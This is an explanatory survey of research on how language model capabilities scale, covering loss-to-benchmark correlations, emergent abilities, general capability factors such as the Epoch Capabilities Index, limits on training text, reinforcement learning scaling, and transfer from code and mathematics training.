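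Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public models that differed in size, design and training data. The models split text into tokens differently, so they measured loss in bits per character, the length of the compressed text divided by its number of characters. A model that compresses the 19 characters of "Rain fell all night" to about 7 bits has a loss of 0.37 bits per character on that sentence. The researchers measured loss on recent web pages, program code and mathematics papers, and compared it with the models' average scores on twelve tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models with lower loss tended to score higher. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would put every point on a falling straight line. Predictions of a model's average score from the line were typically off by about 3 points.

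The researchers overstate this link when they call it a universal principle. They tested only pretrained models, before post-training, and left out any that were too weak to show the abilities being tested. They also excluded three of Alibaba's Qwen models from the mathematics comparison because these had probably been trained on questions from the tests. The correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the task, such as when they compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages. Developers can also raise a model's score on a test without making it better at anything else. Huang and colleagues report that adding multiple-choice questions to one model's training data raised its scores on tests like MMLU by over 10 points but left its TriviaQA score unchanged.

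Comparing models from different companies can't isolate the effect of loss, because the companies also did other things differently. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had better control in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, because they pretrained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested each model repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss had about the same scores on all twelve tests, so a small model trained on more text could match a large one. The researchers saw the same pattern in 28 smaller models that they trained separately.

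On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the beginning as loss fell. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The 2.2 threshold applies only to models with this training text and tokenizer.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the pretraining data mostly determines how loss relates to performance on tasks. Changing the model's size, how it splits text, or even its basic design made little difference. This makes sense because models with the same loss can have learned different things, but models trained on the same data tend to learn much the same things.

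### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers were already arguing about curves that stay flat and then rise. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extending the trend from smaller models, and that further scaling might bring more of them. If so, a laboratory could train a larger model and find that it had an ability nobody had prepared for.

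Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains that if a score depends on xⁿ, a steady rise in x can look sudden. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-token answer only if all ten tokens are right. If its chance of getting each token right is 0.80, and errors are independent, it gets 0.80¹⁰, or 11%, of the answers right. At 0.90 it gets 35%, and at 0.99 it gets 90%. A researcher who counted correct tokens would report a modest rise from 80% to 99%.

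The effect is stronger for weaker models. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it would usually score zero on a 100-question test. Part of the surprise may therefore come from tests too short to detect small improvements.

The toy case doesn't explain why accuracy on each token rises, or how fast it will rise. The jump can still matter, because a program with one wrong token may not run, so users often care about the all-or-nothing score. The toy case also doesn't apply to multiple-choice exams, where a model usually needs to choose only one option and there are no per-token accuracies to multiply.

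That is why the results on MMLU are important. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU using the probability that a model gave to the right option, which can change by any small amount. The curve still stayed flat until loss fell to about 2.2. Their other measure, the Brier score, did improve somewhat before that point. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so it can improve without any new knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that has no information about the answer has an expected Brier score of 1.5 if it picks one option at random with full confidence, but a better score of 0.75 if it gives each option 25%.

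Another explanation is that models learn to use the examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews a study that attributed the apparent jumps to this in-context learning, combined with memory and knowledge of language. This may account for some of the jumps, but it is less convincing for MMLU. RACE, a reading test, also puts multiple-choice examples in the prompt, and scores on it rose steadily from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU is simply harder.

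Chance may also contribute to sudden jumps in task performance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes tests of small networks trained on addition, using longer numbers than those in their training. Networks of the same size that differed only in the random numbers used to set their starting weights and order their training data often split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. A laboratory that trains only one network at each size may see a sudden jump if one network falls in the failing group and the next larger one falls in the successful group. With other random numbers, it could see a smooth rise.

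Some jumps in task performance look smoother when researchers collect more data. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used the scores of existing public models instead of training new ones. They started with 77 pretrained models from 21 families, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, and condensed their scores on standard tests into a few measures of capability. Within a family, these measures rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, though families differed in how much capability they got from the same computation. An S-shaped curve related capability to the score on a more complex task.

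Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how stronger models would do on several tasks that others had called emergent, using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tasks, which require a series of actions, from models weaker than GPT-3.5. The models they predicted already existed, so this is weaker evidence than forecasts made in advance, but they published their fitted laws for others to check against later models.

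Their method predicts scores on some tests from scores on others, without using loss. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that the main measure this method extracts is largely a stand-in for model size, and reports that separating size from capability improves predictions on unfamiliar tests. The dispute is also partly about what "predictable" means. An S-shaped curve has no sudden break, but its first part is nearly flat, so it is hard to tell from results in that part alone when the curve will turn upward.

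### How often scores follow a trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how scores changed as text-prediction loss fell. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved along a smooth curve that fit a simple formula. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or rose abruptly.

The trends also depended on small choices by the researchers. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure their loss on a third text. When Lourie and colleagues used web pages for this, models trained on one collection appeared to learn the question-answering test CoQA sooner, but when they used program code, models trained on the other collection appeared better. On CommonsenseQA, scores went up and down in one study but rose consistently in another that used more answer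 choices. BoolQ scores showed no trend in a study whose models had losses too similar to reveal one, but did show a trend in a study with a wider range of losses.

These findings are compatible with the close correlation that Huang and colleagues reported. Huang and colleagues averaged scores across many tests, which cancels some of the noise, and left out models that hadn't yet acquired the abilities. So a forecaster can learn a good deal from loss about the average score of capable models, but rather little about any one task. The 39% figure comes from one study's models and tasks, and Lourie and colleagues say better methods might raise it.

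Later work has developed such methods, with some success. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that training computation can reliably predict benchmark accuracy directly, without using loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) confirms that performance improves with scale on some tasks but levels off or gets worse on others, and argues that no single formula can fit them all. It trains a neural network to predict a model's future scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the predictions were wrong by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. This method helps developers who already have results from part of a training run, but it is less useful for predicting an ability that nobody has tested yet.

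### Limits on text

Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 292 trillion. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, which was more than ten times the recommended amount for its size, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

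Developers train on more than 20 tokens per parameter because that ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed amount of training compute, and they also have to pay to run the model afterwards. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) explains that a smaller model trained for longer can cost less overall if enough people use it. But training for longer uses up text faster.

The formula gives a rough idea of how a shortage of text would affect loss. A model with 700 billion parameters, trained once on each of 15 trillion tokens, would have a loss of about 1.81, and no larger model could get below 1.77 with the same text. Developers can reuse text, as DeepMind did when it passed through Wikipedia 3.4 times in training Chinchilla, but the original formula assumes mostly new text, so repeated text needs a different formula. Text quality also affects the result, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work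 in which better data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. These calculations show how much text larger models could use, but not how much usable text exists.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have put more effort into reinforcement learning and into models that reason at length before answering. Both can raise task scores without lowering pretraining loss. For example, reinforcement learning can make a model better at mathematics without making it better at predicting web pages. It may even make the model worse at predicting them, because post-training concentrates on answering requests. Huang and colleagues left post-trained models out of their comparison for this reason.

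Longer reasoning spends more computation on answering, which changes the score without changing the model's parameters or its loss. In a simple version, which researchers call self-consistency, the model attempts a problem several times and gives its most common answer. Suppose it gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent. With a majority vote among five attempts it scores 68%, and among 25 about 85%. Real attempts often share the same mistake, so the gain is usually smaller, and voting lowers the score if the model is wrong more often than right.

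Returns from reinforcement learning also follow a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes the share of problems that a model solves, R, after an amount of computation C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

Here A and B are unrelated to the constants in the formula for loss. R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation needed for half the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 80%, B is 1 and C_mid is 100 units, it reaches 50% after 100 units, about 75% after 1,000 and 79% after 10,000, so the last 9,000 units add less than 5 percentage points.

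*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that anyone who stops at 100 units can't easily tell where the ceiling is, and uses a simpler formula for the part of the curve before it flattens. It also shows that models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that loss predicted these later scores better than it predicted scores before reinforcement learning began. Pretraining loss is therefore still useful to a forecaster, who also needs to know how much post-training a developer did and how well. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly finds that public models with similar pretraining computation differ widely after post-training, while the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining computation is more predictable.

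Researchers are now trying to find scaling laws for reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings change in a regular way with the amount of computation. Forecasts of scores don't yet reach as far as those for pretraining. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports very reliable predictions in mathematics up to twice the computation used for the fit, and less reliable ones in coding and planning. For pretraining, Hoffmann and colleagues used one of their three methods to project the best size for a model trained with almost 200 times as much computation as any run used for the projection.

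## Do scores on different tasks rise together?

Average scores across many tests follow text-prediction loss more closely than scores on single tests do. An average is most informative when models that do well on one test also tend to do well on the others, because it then represents the individual scores well. Researchers check for this pattern with methods borrowed from human intelligence testing.

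### From a table to a general factor

A researcher starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. She converts each score into the number of standard deviations above or below that benchmark's average, so that all benchmarks have the same spread. Then she calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. Finally, she finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models when the squared weights add up to one. If all its weights are positive and it accounts for much more of the variation than any other component, it is a general factor.

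Each rescaled column has a variance of 1, so a table of K benchmarks has a total variance of K. The first component's share is its own variance divided by K. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation, r, the share is:

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If twelve benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.79, one factor explains 81% of the variance in their scores, compared with 8% if the benchmarks are unrelated. Saying that one factor explains about 80% of the variance is therefore much the same as saying that the benchmarks correlate at about 0.8, and it does not explain why they correlate.

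Random numbers also produce a first component, so researchers use parallel analysis: they generate many random tables of the same shape and keep only the components that are larger than nearly all the random ones. Factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis, divides up only the variation that benchmarks share and sets aside variation specific to one benchmark, including measurement error. Percentages from factor analysis and principal component analysis are therefore not directly comparable.

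### How closely the scores agree

Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on a coding test as its rank on another coding test would be. Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models.

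Larger tables give similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used July 2026 scores for 96 configurations, each a model at one setting for how long it reasons. Across 12 benchmarks, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance and was the only one to pass parallel analysis. Both studies took their scores from the website Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent. But an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which Zhu cites, found an average correlation of 0.73 among 12 tests in a different set of 591 models.

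The pattern extends to creative tasks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variance in the creativity scores of 83 models across six domains. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. So models that are creative in one domain tend to be creative in others, and this isn't simply because they reason better. A set of tests can therefore have a strong general factor that doesn't cover everything models do.

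Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reached a different answer in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these accounted for 82% of the variance. The language-modelling factor came mainly from tests of how well models predicted text, and its correlation with the reasoning factor was only 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.53. This seems to be evidence against the view that better prediction brings better reasoning.

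Post-training probably explains much of the gap. Eight of the 29 models had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests. These models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (correlation 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50). Mixing tuned and untuned models therefore makes the two abilities look separate, even if lower loss helps reasoning among models with the same post-training.

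The three factors also fitted the data rather poorly, scoring 0.70 on a standard measure where 1 is a perfect fit. They do not rule out a general factor either. The 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, which implies that a single component would explain at least 58% of the variance. The number of further factors a researcher keeps depends partly on the rule used, and Zhu cites an analysis of 60 models that kept eight under looser rules. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much structure lies beneath the general factor.

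### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A researcher can't simply average scores over several years, because few models have taken the same tests. Old models would score zero on the hardest current benchmarks, and new ones get nearly everything right on the old benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this with a model of how scores arise, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

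score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that controls how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On the original scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

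Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that share none. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder, and the researchers can then place a new model tested only on the second on the same scale. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would fit the scores equally well, so they fixed it by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

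The published index rescales these numbers. Epoch AI now builds it from 41 benchmarks and offers separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. Forecasters mainly follow the main index's growth.

The index assumes a general factor, so the evidence for one has to come from how well the index's formula predicts real scores. Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the index misses some differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. A buyer who relied only on the index could therefore choose the wrong model for either task.

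The index also depends on which tests Epoch includes. Mathematics and reasoning probably have too much weight, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because almost all models still score near the bottom of the curve on them. The index doesn't include a model's price or speed.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looks at the second principal component to see what else the scores contain. This component gives positive weight to tests of long tasks on a computer and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The component only just passed parallel analysis, and Epoch had to estimate missing scores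 from similar models. But it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding and agents, which makes it more believable than the statistics alone would.

In that analysis, the general component explained only about half the variance, compared with 79.4% in Zhu's. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tests, since a general factor is likely to look stronger in a narrower set. Epoch included video, games and computer use, while Zhu left out the one benchmark with images because too few models had been tested on it.

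### Release dates and model size

Models released years apart differ in almost every way, and this alone can make unrelated skills correlate. Suppose translation skill is unrelated to arithmetic skill, but developers steadily improve both. Differences in release date give the scores on each skill a standard deviation of 20 points, and everything else adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 10. The two skills then share a variance of 20² = 400 out of a total of 20² + 10² = 500, so they correlate at 0.8. By the formula above, twelve such skills would produce a general factor that explains 82% of the variance, slightly more than Zhu found in real scores.

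Epoch AI gives an example of this problem from its own data. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete, has scores for models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests.

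Researchers can correct for dates by fitting a trend over time to each benchmark and analysing how far each model scores above or below it. In the invented example, this would leave the twelve skills uncorrelated, and the first component's share would drop to about 8%. But when Krakauer (2026) applied this correction to real scores from 19 models on five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component's share fell only from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive.

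Zhu found a comparable drop. In a three-factor version of the analysis, the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, where an even split would give each factor a third. Before the analysis, Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 percentage points, so Zhu reported the 14.9-point drop as a failed test. That narrow miss matters less than the wide 95% interval, which ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu counted each model once instead of treating its settings as separate entries, the drop was 24.1 points. Release date therefore seems to inflate the general factor but is unlikely to account for all of it.

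Removing a trend over time leaves other differences between models in place. Two models released in the same month can differ enormously in size, and larger models tend to do better across tasks. Burnell and colleagues found that the logarithm of model size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.49 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. Kearns's objection that such measures are largely proxies for model size applies here too. Zhu reports that in Kearns's data, subtracting the part of each score that size predicts lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

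Kearns is more concerned with construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Changing only the names in an arithmetic problem, for example, can shift a model's score. He therefore proposes a statistical model that allows for measurement error, in which a language model's size influences a few underlying capabilities and these influence its test scores. This removes the dominant factor and leaves capabilities that are easier to interpret.

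Whether to remove the effects of size and date depends on the question. If larger models really are better at both translation and arithmetic, subtracting the effect of size also subtracts real ability. A forecaster who wants to know how capable models will be in 2028 should keep the effect of size, because those models will probably use more computation. A buyer choosing between two models released this month should remove it. Someone who wants to know whether learning to translate helps with arithmetic should also remove it, since size can improve both skills without either one helping the other.

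### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, also argues that the general factor has been breaking up. He grouped models by release date and analysed each group separately on four benchmarks: MMLU, two sets of mathematics problems and the coding test HumanEval.

| Release period | Models | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
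| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In his account, the factor peaked when every laboratory was improving its models in the same way, by training larger networks on more text. It then declined as laboratories turned to reasoning models, tools and specialised coding data.

The explanation is plausible, but the data are too thin to establish it. The last period has only four models and four benchmarks, too few for parallel analysis, as Krakauer acknowledges. Test ceilings are another possible explanation. Once most models answer over 90% of MMLU correctly, the remaining differences in their scores come more from noise and faulty questions, so MMLU will correlate less with other tests even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before. Zhu's 79.4%, which comes from far more models on newer and harder benchmarks,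 gives no sign that the factor kept weakening into 2026.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores of 19 models and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative. He concludes that, beneath the general factor, skills trade off against each other. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If five benchmarks are equally correlated with one another, the general factor is close to their average and each model's remainders add up to roughly zero, so a high remainder on one benchmark has to come with low ones on others. The correlations between remainders would all be −0.25 even if no skills traded off, and the average Krakauer reports is −0.24.

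Scores on a set of competition mathematics problems and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, still correlated at 0.59, and scores on school mathematics and coding at 0.53. These correlations are some evidence of two groups of skills beneath the general factor, though they again come from only 19 models.

### Tests of paid work

Much of the practical interest in a general factor is in whether it predicts how well models do at professional tasks. If it does, employers and economists could follow one number and worry less about individual tests. Zhu examined four benchmarks meant to stand in for paid work: GDPval, which consists of tasks from various professions; Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work; and two tests of agents that use tools in several steps.

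Zhu first tested whether these four formed a factor of their own after correcting for release date. They did not, making this the second planned test to fail. A separate economic factor appeared only when Zhu extracted three factors, more than parallel analysis supported, and it correlated strongly with the other two.

Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the economic benchmarks, the plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, compared with 46% for release date and size. Using three factors instead of the average raised the figure to 81%. This improvement was small but statistically clear with the best-fitting methods, although the average did better with methods based on decision trees. Three factors also helped with most of the non-economic benchmarks, so a single number loses a little information about nearly every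 benchmark, not just the economic ones.

The 77% is encouraging for forecasting from an index, but it may be too high for a new kind of work. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the eleven. All four also have a fixed scoring method, and their scores may not track how useful a model is in an office.

### What follows for transfer

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them, and transfer between tasks is strong. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and there is no transfer between tasks, so scores rise together only because developers train for all of them.

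Psychologists reached a middle position a century ago when arguing about people's test scores. Spearman thought a general mental energy explained the correlations between tests, but Godfrey Thomson pointed out that they would also arise if each test drew on many small processes and different tests happened to share some of them. The same could be true of language models. A coding test and a mathematics test both require a model to follow instructions, keep track of quantities and avoid mistakes over many steps. Practice at any of these would help with both tests, while practice with a particular programming language might help with only one.

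Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic worked hard on coding and agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks for particular industries is also evidence for it, since they would have less reason to buy these tasks if general ability were enough. But neither observation rules out substantial transfer. Claude's mathematics might have been worse without the work on coding, and the specialised tasks might also be improving other skills.

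Epoch suggests finding an unusual test that developers haven't prepared for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this when they gave ten models three psychological tests designed for people: visual puzzles, a search for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting game whose rules change without warning. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks, which favours the "deep" world, where a general ability underlies the scores. But scores on the image version of the puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with that average. This low correlation could easily be due to chance, since with ten models its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar puzzles the models had seen in training.

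The same experiment shows why a factor found among models may not describe people. Human volunteers solved about 44% of the puzzles when they were presented as text symbols, while people in an earlier study solved 81% when they were presented as images. The models generally did better with text than with images. An index fitted only to models can rank them well but poorly predict which human jobs they could do.

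*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* uses scores from more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks and corrects for many of the models sharing a base model. It infers that general problem-solving ability affects the ability to follow instructions, which in turn affects mathematical ability. If this is right, improving the first ability should improve the other two. But the inference comes from the scores of finished models, so it depends on statistical assumptions about what else might have affected those scores.

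The two worlds lead to different forecasts for skills with little training data or no paying customers. Such a skill would still improve in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would lag behind while the index kept rising. Controlled training experiments test for transfer more directly than a table of scores does.

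## Does training on mathematics, code or conversation improve other skills?

Researchers have run controlled experiments on both pretraining and post-training. For example, they vary the amount of code in a network's training data, then test the network on tasks other than coding.

### Code in pretraining

In the early 2020s, language models trained partly on program code often did well on tests unrelated to programming, which led some researchers to suspect that the code made them better at reasoning in English. This evidence was weak, partly because many companies don't disclose their training data, as Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024). Also, the code versions of open models such as Llama 2 were the original models with extra training, so they differed from the originals in the amount of training data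 as well as the kind.

*To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) compared models trained on text alone with models trained on the same amount of data including code. The models had 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Adding code raised scores by up to 8.2% in natural-language reasoning and up to 4.2% in world knowledge. These gains are relative, so a reasoning score of 50 would rise to at most 54.1. Performance on code rose twelvefold.

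Petty and colleagues got a more mixed result from models with 374 million parameters. In one series, they kept the training data at 132 billion tokens and replaced between 0 and 90% of the English text with code. At 90%, a model trains on only 13 billion tokens of English, so it might do worse just because that is too little English. In a second series, they therefore kept all 132 billion tokens of English and added as much as 132 billion tokens of code. They also built text-only datasets of matching size for comparison.

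Training on more code improved models' arithmetic and their ability to translate sentences into formal notation. In the translation task, a model has to turn a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into an expression that records who ate what, and it has to handle words in grammatical roles they never had in its training examples. But more code could make models worse at tasks that depend on syntax, word formation or factual knowledge.

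On factual knowledge, Petty and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Aryabumi and colleagues. Part of the explanation may be that the 4.2% from Aryabumi and colleagues is a best case, while Petty and colleagues fitted a line through the scores at all shares of code. Both results could hold if a small share of code helps but a large share hurts. The two teams also used different data and model sizes.

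*The Magic Correlations* (2026), which compares nine data mixtures with 25, 35 or 45% code, also reports mixed effects. Models trained on more code tended to score higher on a set of science questions and a test of social reasoning, but lower on physical reasoning. In models with a billion parameters, the share of code correlated negatively with scores on two tests of how sentences relate to each other (−0.53 and −0.68) but weakly and positively with scores on RTE (0.25), a similar test. With only nine mixtures, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.67 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and only the −0.68 result exceeds that, by a small margin. The best-supported benefits of code are in tasks that resemble code, such as producing formal notation.

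An artificial experiment shows clearer transfer. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), models learned from two kinds of text about people and their relationships. Some documents stated single facts, such as who somebody's brother is, and others worked through chains of facts, such as finding the teacher of somebody's brother. The researchers left some facts out of all the chains, then asked questions that needed those facts. Models trained on both kinds of text did better than models trained on either kind alone. They had learned to chain facts together, including facts they had only seen stated singly. The best score fell as the researchers left out more facts, so the skill did not carry over completely.

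At a more realistic scale, *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes adding reasoning examples to pretraining on a trillion tokens. The best model gained 28.4% in mathematics and 9% in code over a model pretrained without them, and a large, varied collection helped more than a small, higher-quality one. Some of the improvement probably comes from direct practice, since collections of worked reasoning tend to contain a lot of mathematics.

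### Mathematics by imitation or by reinforcement

Mathematics is a popular subject for post-training because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether the resulting gains reach other subjects. They tested more than 20 open models, most of which other developers had trained for reasoning, on three groups of four benchmarks. The first group covered mathematics, and the second, "other reasoning", covered science, programming, planning and medicine. The third, "non-reasoning", covered conversation, following instructions, common sense about time, and spotting false statements.

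To compare models, they defined a Transferability Index. The relative gain on a benchmark is the change in score divided by the score before training. The index divides the average relative gain in one group by the average relative gain in mathematics:

index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 50 means that the other group's relative gain was half that of mathematics, and a negative index means that the other group got worse while mathematics improved.

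The paper lists indices for nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, and six trained by reinforcement learning. On non-reasoning tasks, all nine imitation-trained models have negative indices, while five of the six reinforcement-learning models have positive ones. But the two groups had different starting points. Seven of the nine imitation-trained models began as finished assistants, which already followed instructions well and could lose some of that ability. All six reinforcement-learning models began as pretrained models with much more room to improve. In the one pair with the same starting point and the same collection of problems, reinforcement learning still did better on non-reasoning tasks (38.9 against −56.6).

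Huan and colleagues then ran their own experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, using 47,000 mathematics problems. For imitation, a larger model wrote solutions and the researchers kept those with correct final answers. One version of the solutions included long reasoning and the other did not. For reinforcement learning, the model attempted each problem 16 times and received a reward for correct answers. The scores, in percent, were:

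| Benchmark | Before training | Imitation, no long reasoning | Imitation, long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 16.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 13.0 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 77.2 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 22.7 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 48.7 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 23.5 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
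| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 35.0 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (time) | 67.7 | 66.1 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (false statements) | 35.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The model trained by reinforcement learning had relative gains of 328%, 309%, 45% and 21% on the four mathematics benchmarks, an average of 175.9%. Its relative gains on the four non-reasoning benchmarks were 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, an average of 51.6%. The index is therefore 51.6 / 175.9, or 29.3%, which seems to indicate considerable transfer.

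But nearly nine-tenths of that non-reasoning gain comes from CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without CoQA, the index is about 4.6. The starting score of 10.0 is also suspiciously low, since GPT-2, with about a ninth as many parameters, reached 55 on CoQA in 2019, though that score was F1, which is more lenient than the accuracy Huan and colleagues used. The pretrained Qwen model probably understood more of the conversations than its score suggests and lost marks for how it wrote its answers.

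A model can also get a high index by learning little mathematics, because the index divides its gain on other tasks by its gain in mathematics. The model that imitated solutions without long reasoning has an index of 741.5 on "other reasoning", far above any other in the experiment. Its average relative gain was 133.5% on other reasoning but only 18.0% in mathematics. Almost all of the gain on other reasoning came from ACPBench, and the model got worse at programming and medicine. All three trained models scored between 65% and 70% on ACPBench. The untrained model scored 10.7%, which is lower than guessing would give on multiple-choice questions with any ordinary number of options, so it too was probably failing to answer in the required form.

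The raw scores are better evidence than the index. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, the model gained 15 points in science and 11 in programming, and its scores did not fall on any of the eight other benchmarks. Imitation also raised science scores, but it lowered programming scores by 6 to 8 points and instruction-following scores by 27 or more.

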